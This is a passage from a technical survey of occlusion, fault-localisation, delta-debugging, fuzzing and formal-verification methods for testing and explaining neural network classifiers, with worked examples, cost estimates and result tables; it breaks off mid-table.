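Zeiler and Fergus's test covers only a small square at a time, so it reveals little about how much a model relies on the background. In some image collections, people have outlined every object, and a tester can use the outlines to remove, say, all the cars from a street scene at once. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) removed selected objects from photographs this way and measured how the outputs changed for image classifiers and for segmentation networks, which label every pixel. One network relied heavily on the presence of cars to find the sidewalk.

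*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) uses this kind of test to search for unwanted patterns. Its method, Spire, hides one type of object and counts how often the prediction for another type changes. In one classifier, hiding the people changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. Such a classifier may fail to detect a racket when no people are in the image, such as one hanging on a wall.

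The 63% could include effects other than removing the player, because hiding a player may also cover part of the racket's handle, and the fill used to hide the player can influence the network. Hiding an equally large area elsewhere in the same photographs would show how much of the change comes from removing the player.

Both studies also used edited images as extra training data to reduce the dependence. Shetty and colleagues found that this improved results on objects in unusual surroundings without reducing performance on ordinary photographs.

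These tests need few passes because a photograph contains only a few types of object. With three types per photograph, 100,000 photographs take 300,000 passes, or five minutes at 1,000 passes a second. Drawing the outlines takes most of the effort, and filling the holes realistically may take longer than running the classifier.

### Recommender systems with thousands of inputs

A recommender system predicts which videos or products a user will choose. Engineers test its features mainly to find which ones they can delete, since every feature takes up memory and slows down the service. *LeAP* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-ranking model at the video company Bilibili that handles more than a billion requests a day. The model has over 500 features, some of them single numbers and others lists of up to 256, for a total of more than 12,000 numbers. With so many features, Huang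 and colleagues could run ordinary permutation importance on only 1% of their data.

Shuffling can also underrate features that rarely hold a real value. Many features hold a default value in more than 99% of rows, for instance because they describe something few users have ever done. Suppose a feature has a real value in 1% of rows. After a shuffle, about 1% of rows have lost a real value, another 1% have gained one from a different user, and the remaining 98% are unchanged. If the error rises by 0.3 in the rows that changed, the average rise is only 0.006. A feature that raises the error by 0.01 in every row ranks higher, although the rare feature matters 30 times as much to the users it affects.

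Huang and colleagues call this a bias against rare features. The score correctly measures the average loss, but an engineer who deletes every feature with a low score will make the service worse for users with unusual interests. Sampling 1% of the data worsens this problem, because few of the sampled rows contain a real value. Dividing the score by the share of rows that changed would show the effect on the users in those rows.

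SHARK, a 2023 method, replaces shuffling with a Taylor approximation, which estimates the change in error from the slope of the error. According to Huang and colleagues, the amount of computation still grows with the number of features. They also say that SHARK can overlook features that matter in combination, because it deletes features one at a time and retrains the model between deletions.

LeAP scores all the features during a single training run. For each batch of rows, it makes a shuffled copy of every feature and gives the model a mixture:

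mixed value = g × real value + (1 − g) × shuffled value

Each feature has its own gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts along with the model. A penalty on g pushes every gate towards 0, and a gate stays open only if the real values reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is proportional to the average distance between the real and shuffled values, so it is small for a feature that rarely changes when shuffled and large for a feature that is a list of 256 numbers.

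The table shows how Bilibili's measure of ranking accuracy changed after the engineers deleted the lowest-scoring features. They count a difference of 0.001 as significant.

| Numbers deleted | Ordinary shuffling, 1% of the data | Gates without the adjusted penalty | LeAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | −0.0001 | No change | No change |
| About 1,900 | −0.003 | −0.0002 | No change |
| About 3,600 | – | −0.02 | No change |
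| About 6,400 | – | – | About −0.001 |

LeAP processed the full dataset in less time than ordinary shuffling needed for 1% of it. The company then deleted more than 3,600 of the 12,000 numbers from the live service, and several weeks of tests with real users showed no change in its main business measures. This is strong evidence that LeAP works for this purpose, but weaker evidence that learned gates rank features better than shuffling does, because the shuffling test had a hundredth of the data. On four public datasets, LeAP did only slightly better than SHARK when each kept half of the features, and the difference grew when each kept a quarter.

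Like refitting, LeAP shows which features a model can learn to do without, because the model keeps learning while the gates close. On a dataset of film ratings, the gate for the film's ID number closed because the title carried the same information. An engineer who wants a smaller model can delete the ID, but the original model may have relied on it.

### A budget for one million images

The choice of method makes a large difference to the cost of testing a million photographs. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

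- Each photograph has 224×224 pixels, and the tester wants one heatmap for the most probable class.
- One graphics card runs 1,000 forward passes a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A backward pass takes as long as two forward passes.
- Loading the photographs and saving the heatmaps takes no extra time.
- The square is 32 pixels wide. With 8-pixel steps it has 625 positions, and without overlap it has 49. Each test also includes one pass on the intact photograph.
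- The coarse-to-fine search tries the 49 positions first, then a quarter of the 625.
- Storing and reusing layers makes each pass three times as fast. This is less than the 3.9 times that Krypton achieved for VGG16, because the square here is larger.
- Training a FastSHAP explainer takes 694 minutes, as it did for CIFAR-10, and the explainer runs as fast as the classifier.

| Method | Forward passes per photograph, or equivalent | Time on one card | Rent |
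|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap | 3 | 50 minutes | $2 |
| FastSHAP | 1, plus training | 12 hours | $24 |
| Square without overlap | 50 | 14 hours | $28 |
| Coarse-to-fine search with layer reuse | 69 | 19 hours | $38 |
| Coarse-to-fine search | 206 | 2.4 days | $114 |
| Square with 8-pixel steps and layer reuse | 209 | 2.4 days | $116 |
| Square with 8-pixel steps | 626 | 7.2 days | $348 |
| RISE with 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 46 days | $2,222 |

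So even the full sliding-square test is affordable for a small convolutional network. This estimate depends more on the model's speed than on any other assumption. At ten passes a second, the same test would take two years on one card and cost about $35,000, and whether anyone ran it would depend on how much a coarse-to-fine search saved. If that slower model were a transformer, the tester would also lose most of the benefit of layer reuse.

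The totals are very different for other kinds of data. A table with a million rows and 20 columns, each shuffled five times, takes 101 million predictions, which a small model making 180,000 predictions a second would finish in about nine minutes. Screening every mutation in a million DNA sequences of 1,000 bases takes 3 billion passes, or 35 days at 1,000 passes a second. A tenfold speedup like fastISM's would cut this to three and a half days.

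To answer a global question, such as how often the classifier relies on the background, a tester can run the full 8-pixel test on a random sample of 10,000 photographs instead of all one million. This takes 1.7 hours and costs less than $4, but the sampling error is ten times that of the whole collection. If every photograph needs a heatmap, the tester can use one of the cheaper methods and run the full test on 1,000 random photographs, which takes about ten minutes, to see how often the two methods disagree.

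## From 2019: locating, shrinking and steering towards failures

A fuzzing run can leave an engineer with thousands of failing inputs and no explanation for any of them. Engineers who test ordinary software had this problem long before neural networks became common, and they found ways to locate the faulty line in a program and to cut a failing input down to the few characters that trigger the failure. Both methods change something, run the program again and check the result, so researchers could apply them to trained models with little adaptation. Later work computed importance scores first and used them to choose what a fuzzer should change next.

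### Locating: from faulty lines to important pixels

Statistical fault localisation needs a set of tests, some of which fail, and a record of the lines of code that each test runs. A line that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is a likely culprit. There are hundreds of formulas for turning such records into a ranking. A well-known one, Tarantula, is

suspicion = F / (F + P)

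where F is the share of failing tests that run the line and P is the share of passing tests that run it. Suppose two tests fail and eight pass. A line that runs in both failing tests and one passing test scores 1 / (1 + 0.125) = 0.89. A line that runs in every test scores 0.5, and a line that runs only in passing tests scores 0. The engineer then reads the code in order of score.

Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, applied the same idea to images. Their tool, DeepCover, works in five steps:

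1. Make many copies of an image and mask a random set of pixels in each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record whether it still gives the original label.
3. For each pixel, count the copies of four kinds: pixel masked or visible, label kept or lost.
4. Rank the pixels with a formula such as Tarantula's.
5. Start from a fully masked image and restore pixels in rank order until the label returns.

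The restored pixels are a sufficient subset, meaning that the model still gives the label when all other pixels are masked. Tarantula's formula applies to pixels if masking a pixel counts as running a line of code and losing the label counts as failing a test.

Suppose an image has four pixels, A, B, C and D, and a classifier labels it "dog" if A and at least one of B and C are visible. D doesn't affect the label. Six masked copies of the image each hide a different pair of pixels. The two copies that hide B and D or C and D keep the label, and the other four lose it.

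| Pixel | Masked, label lost | Masked, label kept | Visible, label lost | Visible, label kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |

For B, the formula gives (2/4) / (2/4 + 1/2) = 0.5. Restoring A alone doesn't bring back "dog", but restoring A and B does, so the explanation is {A, B}. A leave-one-out test would have scored B and C at zero. D scores above zero although the classifier ignores it, but only the order of the scores matters. The procedure stops at the first set that works, so it does not report that {A, C} would also have worked.

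RISE also uses random masks, but it averages the model's confidence over the copies in which a pixel is visible. DeepCover also uses the copies in which the pixel is hidden. It needs only the label, so it works on a service that returns no probabilities, but it cannot detect a drop in confidence that leaves the label unchanged.

### How well DeepCover did

Sun and colleagues ran DeepCover on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the VGG16 network. For nearly 40% of them, a tenth of the pixels or less was enough to restore the label. That was twice the share for Extremal, the 2019 successor to Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks. But a small explanation is weak evidence of a correct one, and DeepCover bases its ranking on whether the label survives masking, which is also what the size test measures.

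A better test uses images in which the location of the evidence is already known. Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda into unrelated photographs to make 1,000 images that two classifiers both labelled "red panda". The evidence for the label had to lie in the pasted part. The table shows how often the top-ranked pixels matched that part at three levels of required overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two regions together cover).

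| Required overlap | DeepCover | Extremal | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7% | 70.7% | 55.8% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 54.9% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 25.7% | 0% |

DeepCover found the panda most often, but RISE outlined it best when the match had to be close. The ranking also depends on which methods are compared. When *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) added more methods to the panda test, RAP, which needs access to the network's internals, came first with 91.0%.

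DeepCover also did well at locating hidden triggers in networks. An attacker can train a face-recognition network to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest were enough to locate the pattern in 80% of cases. An engineer who suspects such tampering could use DeepCover without access to the network's weights.

The ranking takes fairly little compute. Cutting the number of masked copies from 2,000 to 200 enlarged the explanations by only 3% of the image on average. At 1,000 forward passes a second, this cut reduces the time needed to run the masked copies from 2 seconds to 0.2.

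### From random masks to a search

Random masks work less well when the evidence lies in several separate places. On photographs of partly hidden objects, DeepCover's explanations took up 37.8% of the image on average. A new version in *Explanations for Occluded Images* needed less than 13%. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), the tool is now called ReX.

ReX cuts the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier with every combination of them visible. A rectangle scores 1 if it alone is enough for the label, 1/2 if the smallest sufficient combination that includes it has two rectangles, and so on. ReX then cuts each rectangle in a sufficient combination into four again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. It repeats the search from 20 random starting cuts, averages the scores, and restores pixels in rank order as DeepCover does.

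If each round narrows the search to a quarter of the previous area, a 224×224 image takes seven rounds. Each round has 14 combinations to try, so the 20 searches take about 2,000 passes. The search assumes that important pixels lie inside important rectangles. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) states that this assumption can fail in principle, particularly on adversarial images, but reports no such failures in practice.

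The same paper compared ReX with other methods by restoring pixels in each method's order until the label returned. The table shows the average share of pixels that had to be restored in ImageNet photographs, and roughly how long each method took to produce a heatmap on one graphics card.

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | Time for the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 4 seconds |
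| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | Almost none |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4 seconds |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 10 seconds |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 3 seconds |

Restoring the pixels takes extra passes, which brought ReX's total time to about 6 seconds and Grad-CAM's to about 4. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM gave nearly as small a subset as ReX in less time, but ReX has the advantage of needing no access to the network's internals. On the transformer, Grad-CAM's ranking was of little use. LIME came closer to ReX there and had a better insertion score, 0.73 to ReX's 0.69. All the tools ran with their default settings rather than with equal numbers of passes.

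ReX's deletion scores were often worse than those of the gradient methods, and *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* argues that this is a defect of the score. One photograph of a starfish contains four separate regions, each enough on its own to produce the label. A heatmap that marks all four gets a poor deletion score because the label doesn't change until all four are removed. When an input has redundant evidence, a poor deletion score may mean only that no ranking could have done better.

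The masking colour is another possible weakness. *Explanations for Occluded Images* tried colours from black to white and found that the average overlap between the explanations and objects pasted in front of the subject changed by less than 4%. Jain and colleagues had found that LIME's explanations barely agreed from one colour to the next. These results may not conflict, because the average overlap can stay about the same while individual explanations change.

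### Shrinking: delta debugging

Suppose a program crashes on a file of 10,000 characters. Most of them probably have nothing to do with the crash, and an engineer would much rather debug a file of ten. Delta debugging, an algorithm by Zeller and Hildebrandt, does the cutting automatically:

1. Split the input into n pieces, starting with n = 2.
2. Run the program on each piece alone. If one still causes the failure, keep only that piece and start again with n = 2.
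3. Otherwise, remove one piece at a time and run the program on the rest. If the failure persists, keep the rest and continue with n − 1 pieces (but at least two).
4. If neither works, double n and try again with smaller pieces.
5. Stop when the pieces are single characters and the program needs every one of them to fail.

For example, an eight-character input might crash a program only if it contains both the third and sixth characters. Neither half nor any quarter crashes the program on its own. Removing the first quarter leaves characters 3 to 8, which still crash it. Removing the last quarter then leaves 3 to 6, and single deletions leave 3 and 6. This takes 16 runs if the algorithm remembers earlier results, whereas a brute-force search has 254 shorter inputs to try.

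The result is "1-minimal", which means that removing any single remaining character would stop the failure. A smaller failing input may still exist, because removing two characters together might preserve the failure even when removing either alone does not. In the worst case, the number of runs grows with the square of the input's length.

To use the algorithm on a model, a tester replaces the condition "the program still crashes" with "the model still gives the same answer". *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) did this for four small models of program code. Two suggest a name for a Java method from its body, and two look for a place in a Python function where the programmer used the wrong variable. The inputs averaged about 80 tokens (words and symbols). In the wrong-variable task, the variables had to stay in the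 input.

| Model | Task | Share of removable tokens deleted | Shortened versions tried | Time per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | Naming | 62% | 351 | 106 seconds |
| Code2Seq | Naming | 61% | 355 | 59 seconds |
| Recurrent network | Wrong variable | 94% | 237 | 3.7 seconds |
| Transformer | Wrong variable | 89% | 241 | 3.0 seconds |

The naming models accept only code that follows Java's grammar, and only about 37 of the 350 versions did. Checking and preparing each version added a lot of time, so the number of forward passes is a poor measure of running time here.

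In one example, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`. Deletion character by character reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and the model still chose the name with a probability of 0.79. The original had several clues that this was Android code, and the deletions removed them all. The probability stayed at 0.98 or above while most of them disappeared, so the model hardly relied on them.

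Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on small patterns as shortcuts and make almost no use of the function as a whole. A partial check supports the choice of tokens. In the three models with attention layers, between 64% and 86% of the surviving tokens were also among those with the highest attention weights. The size of the reduced input didn't help to spot mistakes, because inputs shrank by 65% on average when the prediction was wrong and by 63% when it was correct.

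Each of these models was trained on a single task, and Rabin and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks might discourage shortcuts. Current coding models train on far more varied material, so the percentages may not apply to them. The method would still work, since it requires only the model's outputs.

### Sufficient input subsets

Delta debugging returns one small input. An engineer may also want to know how many separate pieces of evidence the original contained. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features whose values alone lead to the same decision. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), which applies the method to models of code, gives three conditions for a full collection of such subsets:

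- Each subset alone keeps the model's output at or above a threshold τ.
- No smaller part of a subset does so.
- With all the subsets masked, the output of whatever remains is below τ.

For the OR function with both inputs present and τ = 1, the collection consists of {A} and {B}, so it lists both pieces of evidence.

Carter and colleagues find the subsets by backward selection. The procedure tries removing each remaining feature, deletes the one whose removal lowers the output least, and repeats until none are left. It then restores the features in reverse order until the output reaches τ. To find the next subset, the tester masks the first and starts over. Zhou and colleagues had deleted segments of scenes in much the same way in 2014, but they found only one set per image.

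With d features, one round of deletions takes d(d + 1)/2 passes. A 120-word review needs 7,260 passes, which take about seven seconds at 1,000 passes a second. A 224×224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and needs 1.26 billion passes, which take about two weeks at the same speed. Large images therefore need features larger than one pixel, or a shortcut such as gradients.

### Confident answers on meaningless fragments

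The fragments left by these searches often make no sense to people. In 2018, Shi Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word from a model's input as long as the answer stayed the same. When they had cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", the model still gave the same answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. In 2021, Carter and colleagues found that classifiers of small photographs stayed confident with 95% of each image masked, although people could not make out the object from the remaining pixels.

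One view is that such results reveal more about the test than about the model. A program should cope with any file, so a crash on a two-character file is a bug. But nobody has specified what a classifier should answer when its input is the word "did". The classifier has to spread its probabilities over a fixed list of answers, and its training data contained no fragments. There are also about 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a small photograph, and the algorithm searches for one that keeps the classifier confident. Finding one does not mean that the classifier is confident on fragments in general.

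Carter's group reported in 2021 that the fragments contain real statistical patterns, and that new networks trained on the fragments alone could reach high accuracy. As with ROAR, some of that accuracy could come from the positions of the pixels. A classifier that depends on such patterns may fail when the camera or the background changes. Feng's group also trained models to be less certain about shortened inputs, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. High confidence in fragments is therefore avoidable, so it seems fair to count it as a fault in the model.

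A fragment can be sufficient on its own even if the model weighs everything when given the whole input, so this is a different fault from ignoring the rest of the input. The tester can check this with a few more passes. In the Android example, the tester would change the inner call to `onCreate` in the complete method and leave the other clues alone. If the predicted name changes, the model relied on the call. If it doesn't, the other clues were also enough, and "shortcut" is too strong a word.

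### Steering: XMutant

Random mutations waste many runs on parts of the input that the model hardly uses. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, describe a fuzzer that computes importance scores for the current input and is more likely to mutate the parts that score highly. They tested it on three tasks:

- **Film reviews.** The model classifies a review as positive or negative. A mutation replaces a word with a synonym or adds one, so that "promptly" becomes "promptly and quickly".
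- **Handwritten digits.** The fuzzer describes each digit by curves that run through control points, and a mutation moves one point. This changes the shape of the stroke instead of adding noise to the pixels.
- **Driving.** A network steers a car in a simulator. A mutation moves one of the points that define the road, and the test fails if the car leaves the road.

For a digit, XMutant adds up the heatmap values of the pixels around each control point, giving closer pixels more weight. It then picks a control point at random, with higher totals more likely to be chosen, and moves it towards the centre of the surrounding importance. For a road, it makes a heatmap for every camera frame and favours the stretches where the heatmap changes most between consecutive frames, because earlier work had linked such changes to poor driving.

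The baseline was DeepJanus, a test generator that makes the same kinds of mutation but chooses them at random. The table shows the share of inputs for which each fuzzer had found a failure after half the allowed mutations and after all of them. The XMutant figures are for one of its best configurations on each task.

| Task | Inputs | Mutations allowed per input | DeepJanus, halfway | XMutant, halfway | DeepJanus, end | XMutant, end |
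|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 174 | 100 | 21% | 64% | 32% | 76% |
| Digits | 1,977 | 1,000 | 43% | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| Driving | 55 | 30 | 65% | 95% | 84% | 95% |

The method found about 132 failing reviews against the baseline's 56, and 1,957 digits against 1,384, but only 52 roads against 46. Every configuration that Chen and colleagues tried found more failures than the baseline, so the result does not depend on picking the best one afterwards.

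For the digits, most of the gain came from the direction of the move. When XMutant used the SmoothGrad heatmap to choose a control point but moved it in a random direction, it ended at 78%, not far above DeepJanus. In the driving task, results were similar whether XMutant moved the road towards the side with more importance, towards the side with less, or at random.

### Are the failures real?

Because mutations can turn one digit into another, Chen and colleagues asked ten people to identify digits the classifier had got wrong. They recognised about 90% as digits, but only about 70% as the intended digit. If the 70% share holds for all of XMutant's failures, the 99% in the table falls to about 69%. XMutant still leads, because DeepJanus did worse on both measures and its validity declined as mutations accumulated.

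An automatic check gave a higher figure, accepting about 95% of XMutant's digits because they resembled the original dataset. But it didn't test whether a digit had changed into another, so a clear "8" would pass whatever digit it started as. For the reviews, a language model from OpenAI judged at least 89% to be meaningful and at least 75% to have kept their original sentiment. The roads only had to meet simple rules, such as not crossing themselves.

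Chen and colleagues also compared XMutant with fuzzers that alter pixels directly. XMutant produced failures for 74% of 2,000 digits and took 0.33 seconds per failure, compared with 60% and 0.65 seconds for DLFuzz. DeepXplore produced 44 failures, or 2.2% (the paper's table gives 0.02%). But Chen and colleagues ran it with a setting that adds noise only in a window at the upper left of the image, where a digit has few strokes. Pei and colleagues had found hundreds of disagreements from the same number of seeds when they ran DeepXplore with lighting changes.

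### When the scores repay their cost

Computing importance scores before every mutation slows each step down. If guidance cuts the number of steps by a factor of k, it saves time only when

time for the scores < (k − 1) × time for one mutation and test

For the digits, DeepJanus needed 1,000 steps to reach 70%, while XMutant with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, needed fewer than 200. So k is at least 5, and computing the scores can take up to the time of four tests. A gradient heatmap takes about three forward passes, which is within that limit, but even a coarse occlusion test with 49 positions far exceeds it.

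LIME failed for this reason. It guided the search well on the film reviews, reaching 32% in 20 steps where DeepJanus took 100. But k was again about 5, too small to make up for LIME's many passes, and Chen and colleagues call LIME unsuitable for generating tests. With the gradient methods, XMutant was still faster than DeepJanus after they counted the extra time.

The calculation changes when each test is slow. In the driving task k is only about 2, so scoring can take up to the length of one simulated drive before it cancels the time saved. If a drive lasts a minute and produces 1,000 frames, gradient heatmaps for all of them take about three seconds at 1,000 passes a second. Occlusion with 49 positions takes 49 seconds, nearly all the time saved. A tester without access to the network's gradients could keep more of that time by covering fewer positions or scoring only every tenth frame.

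## From 2019: proving what samples can only suggest

If a sliding square never changes a classifier's label, the tester knows only that the label stayed the same at the positions tried. With 8-pixel steps, a 32-pixel square visits 625 of the 37,249 whole-pixel positions in a 224×224 photograph, or 1.7%. The tester has also used only one size and one colour, and has not tried two squares at once. An untested occlusion could still change the label. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows a network that labels a 70 km/h sign "30 km/h" after changes to a 5×5 block of pixels. On another sign, a 3×3 block of a single colour was enough to change the label.

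More computing closes some of the gaps. For a single photograph, it is feasible to try the square at every whole-pixel position, which settles the question for that size and colour. But the square has too many possible colourings to try them all, and a real sticker can also lie between pixels. Researchers turned to proofs to cover such cases.

### How a verifier works

An exact verifier either proves that a property, such as "the label stays the same", holds for all allowed inputs or returns a counterexample, unless it runs out of time. Most of the networks in this work consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), so each unit either outputs zero or passes z on unchanged. Once we know which of the two each unit does, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 20 units have about a million combinations, and 600 have about 10¹⁸⁰. Solvers can rule out many combinations at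 once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

A faster kind of verifier only calculates bounds. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. Suppose the first input, x₁, can take any value from 0 to 1 while the other two stay at 1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network puts class 1 between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55, so class 2 always scores higher. If the ranges had overlapped, the result would have been "unknown", because the calculation does not account for both scores depending on the same x₁.

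### Sufficient subsets with a proof

In the toy network, inputs 2 and 3 form a sufficient subset with a proof. The searches described earlier show only that a subset keeps the decision for the replacement values they tried. A proved subset S must meet a stronger condition:

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i

The tester chooses ε, the range within which the other features may vary, all at the same time.

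Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find such a subset by freeing one feature at a time:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one more feature and ask the solver whether any allowed values of all the free features change the decision.
3. If none do, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Continue until every feature has had one turn.

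*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) goes through an example with nine features. The solver finds no counterexample (an altered input that gets a different label) when features 1, 2 and 3 can vary. It finds one when feature 4 can vary too, so feature 4 stays fixed. The same happens with features 5 and 8, so the result is {4, 5, 8}, with a counterexample for each.

This takes one solver call per feature. One round is enough, because a feature that fails its check would also fail later, when more features are free. The resulting subset is therefore minimal, meaning that removing any single feature from it would break the guarantee.

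Step 2 has to test each feature together with those already freed. For the OR function with both inputs at 1, freeing either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, but freeing both can change it. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the general reason why separate checks can't justify freeing several features. If the algorithm starts with A, it frees A, finds that B has to stay fixed, and reports only {B}. If it starts with B, it reports only {A}, so a freed feature is not necessarily one that the model ignores.

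### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

As with delta debugging, a minimal result need not be the smallest one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) draws this distinction for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. Suppose four contributions add up to 5, and the decision holds as long as the total stays positive. Freeing the features can lower the total by at most 4, 2, 2 and 0.5. If the algorithm starts with the feature that can lower the total by 4, it can then free only the one that can lower it by 0.5, so two features stay fixed. If it starts with the smallest drops, it can free three features and leave only one fixed, though both results are minimal.

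Sorting the drops always finds the smallest subset in an additive model. In most networks, however, a feature's effect depends on which other features are free, so no fixed order is sure to find it. The tester has to determine whether *some* subset of a given size keeps the decision for *all* values of the remaining features. Checking one candidate is already NP-complete, and there may be exponentially many. Ignatiev and colleagues' problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP and probably much more.

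Ignatiev and colleagues tried both searches on twelve small tables with 9 to 32 features, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. With the better of two types of solver, finding a minimal subset took less than a second on average. On three tables, the search for the smallest subsets did not get through all the rows in 30 minutes. Where it finished, the smallest subsets were only modestly smaller than the minimal ones. On voting records from the US Congress, like those Breiman used, the minimal subsets contained 4.6 of the 16 votes on average and the smallest ones 3.5.

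Images were much harder. For networks that distinguished two handwritten digits, finding a minimal subset took 53 seconds on average, and the subset contained 64% of the 784 pixels. No search for a smallest subset finished within an hour.

### VeriX: a limited range and a better order

Ignatiev and colleagues let a free pixel take any value, which forces many pixels into the subset. VeriX limits the change to ε. It also uses an occlusion test to decide which pixels to free first, setting each pixel to zero or inverting it and starting with those that have the lowest scores. On handwritten digits, this reduced the average subset to 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. On traffic signs, the average was 357 pixels, compared with 384. The occlusion test does not prove that a subset is sufficient, but the order it produces helps the verifier find smaller subsets.

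| | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 ReLU units in two layers | Two small convolutional layers and 20 ReLU units |
| Pixels to check | 784 | 1,024 |
| Allowed change ε | 5% of the brightness range | 0.5% |
| Pixels in the subset | 181 | 357 |
| Time per image | 175 seconds | 854 seconds |

For the traffic signs, the proof shows that the label stays the same if each of the other 667 pixels gets brighter or darker by about one of the 256 brightness levels. A grey square or a different background would change the pixels far more. Choosing ε is difficult in general. For one handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that no pixel had to stay fixed when ε was 1%, so the subset was empty, while larger values of ε forced more and more pixels into it.

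They also compared VeriX with Anchors, which uses sampling to look for image segments that are almost sufficient. They combined each of Anchors' explanations with 1,000 other images, and the label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. They list VeriX's explanations as 100% robust, but that figure refers to changes of at most ε, which are much milder than a new background. The comparison therefore shows that Anchors' subsets were often insufficient, but not that VeriX's would have passed the same test.

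Another experiment used a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. Wu and colleagues set ε at 5% and suggest that modest changes, such as different weather, will not compromise taxiing. The proof doesn't support this, because it applies only when the pixels in the subset stay constant, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too.

### Larger networks, looser bounds

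An exact VeriX run took 3.6 hours per image on a larger convolutional network for traffic signs. By replacing the exact solver with bounds, Wu and colleagues analysed a network with 106,416 ReLU units in 2.4 hours per image. When the bounds are inconclusive, VeriX has to keep the pixel fixed, so the guarantee still holds but the subset can be larger than necessary. On the small digit network, the subset grew from 181 pixels to 331.

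Other researchers have reduced the number or difficulty of the solver calls. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that checks pixels in batches. If one solver call proves half of the remaining pixels irrelevant, it replaces hundreds of calls. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike to make a much smaller network whose output ranges contain the original network's outputs. Any subset of inputs that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. They then gradually restore neurons, shrinking the subset until it is minimal for the original network as well.

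Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels with a single calculation. For each rival class, they compute an upper bound on its score minus the correct class's score, and the most that each free pixel could add to that bound. Suppose a rival is at least 3 points behind, and four pixels could close the gap by at most 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.8 points. The first three could close it by at most 2.5 points in total, so all three can be freed if they also can't close the gap for any other rival class. All four could close it by up to 3.3 points, so the calculation can't justify freeing them together. This method produced the first such explanations for a ResNet on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, where exact methods become impractical. As with VeriX's bounds, the subsets may be larger than necessary.

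### Every position of a patch

A verifier can also determine whether any patch of a given size changes the label, which is the question behind the sliding-square test. Guo and colleagues' tool, OccRob, adds four layers in front of the network under test. These layers take the patch's position, size and colouring and output the covered image. The solver then searches over positions and colours.

For a patch of height h whose top edge is at row a, the new layers first calculate how much of row i it covers:

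cover(i) = max(0, 1 − max(0, a − i) − max(0, i − (a + h − 1)))

They do the same for columns, and a pixel's cover is max(0, row cover + column cover − 1). The pixel's value then moves towards the patch's colour by that fraction. These steps use the same max(0, z) operation as the rest of the network, so an existing verifier can handle them.

Suppose an image of 2×2 pixels has values 0.4 and 0.6 in the first row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the second. A black one-pixel patch at row 1, column 2 turns the 0.6 into 0. If the patch moves to row 1.5, it covers half of each pixel in the second column, and their values become 0.3 and 0.36. The formula is less accurate when a patch lies between pixels in both directions. A one-pixel patch at row 1.5, column 1.5 should cover a quarter of each of the four pixels, but the formula calculates a cover of 0 for each, which leaves the image unchanged.

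OccRob handles patches of one fixed colour and patches in which every pixel may change independently by up to ε. To save time, it splits the possible patch positions into smaller areas and first checks the labels that the network ranks as most likely. Guo and colleagues tested it on the first 30 images of two datasets, handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table shows the digit results for a fully connected network of 600 ReLU units, in which each unit takes input from the whole previous layer.

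| Patch | Change allowed per pixel | Images proved safe | Images with a counterexample | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 5% | 28 | 2 | 120 seconds |
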